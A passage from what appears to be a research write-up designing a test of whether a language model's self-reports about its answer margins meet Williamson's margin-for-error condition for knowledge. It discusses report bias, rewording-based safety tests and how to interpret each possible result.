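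The report also has a margin, because the model chooses it from among possible tokens. Suppose the log-odds of reporting "A" are 0.5m + 1, where m is the answer's margin and is positive when A leads, and the model always gives the more probable report. It then reports A whenever m is above −2, so its reports are wrong when B leads by less than 2 and right otherwise. If A and B lead equally often at every margin size, a plot of accuracy against margin size shows 50% up to 2 and 100% beyond it. A constant bias towards A causes this pattern, though it looks like imprecision near the boundary. Plotting accuracy against the signed margin reveals the bias, because all the errors fall between −2 and zero, where B leads but the model still reports A.

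It is safer to show the results both with and without an adjustment for this confound. The adjustment compares only questions with equally wide report margins. If a narrow choice margin itself causes a narrow report margin, this comparison would remove the effect under test.

A report can be accurate without being knowledge. Suppose answer A leads answer B by a small margin, the model reports A, and B takes the lead in four of ten rewordings. If the model still reports A in all ten, its original report was true but unsafe. If it switches to B in exactly those four, its reports are safe in Berker's sense. Testing for safety therefore requires a report for each rewording as well as for the original question.

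Even safe reports may not involve monitoring an internal state. Singh and colleagues point out that a fixed rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a hidden state passed a threshold. The output could be reliable even if the system represented nothing about its own state.

### What each result would mean

The first step is to check whether m/s works as a distance, which doesn't require self-reports. If questions with a low m/s don't change their answers more often under new rewordings than questions with a high m/s, then m/s is a poor measure of closeness, and a flat curve of report accuracy is not evidence for or against the margin-for-error principle. Reports that follow the raw margin but not m/s are not evidence either way, because the estimates of s may just be too noisy.

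| Does m/s predict changed answers? | Reports | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | False reports cluster near zero, at equal difficulty and on both sides | Supports the prediction |
| Yes | Reports follow the leading option even near zero | Counts against it |
| Yes | Accuracy is near 50% even at wide margins | The reports carry no information about the state |
| No | Any pattern | The distance measure is poor |

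For the first result to be strong evidence, the reports should also stay the same in some rewordings where the leading option changes, as Srinivasan's premise predicts. For the second, the reports have to be clearly more accurate than the model would be if it just answered again. At m/s = 0.5, answering again would be accurate about 69% of the time, so 95 accurate reports out of 100 would be hard to explain by chance.

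Such a result still wouldn't refute Williamson's principle, which is a condition on knowledge, not on how often reports are true. It would count against applying Srinivasan's premise about dispositions to that model. If the model's reports switched exactly at zero while their probabilities changed gradually, Berker could call the reports reliable. Srinivasan could reply that the model was almost as confident in the same report just across the boundary, where it was false. More accuracy data wouldn't settle that disagreement.
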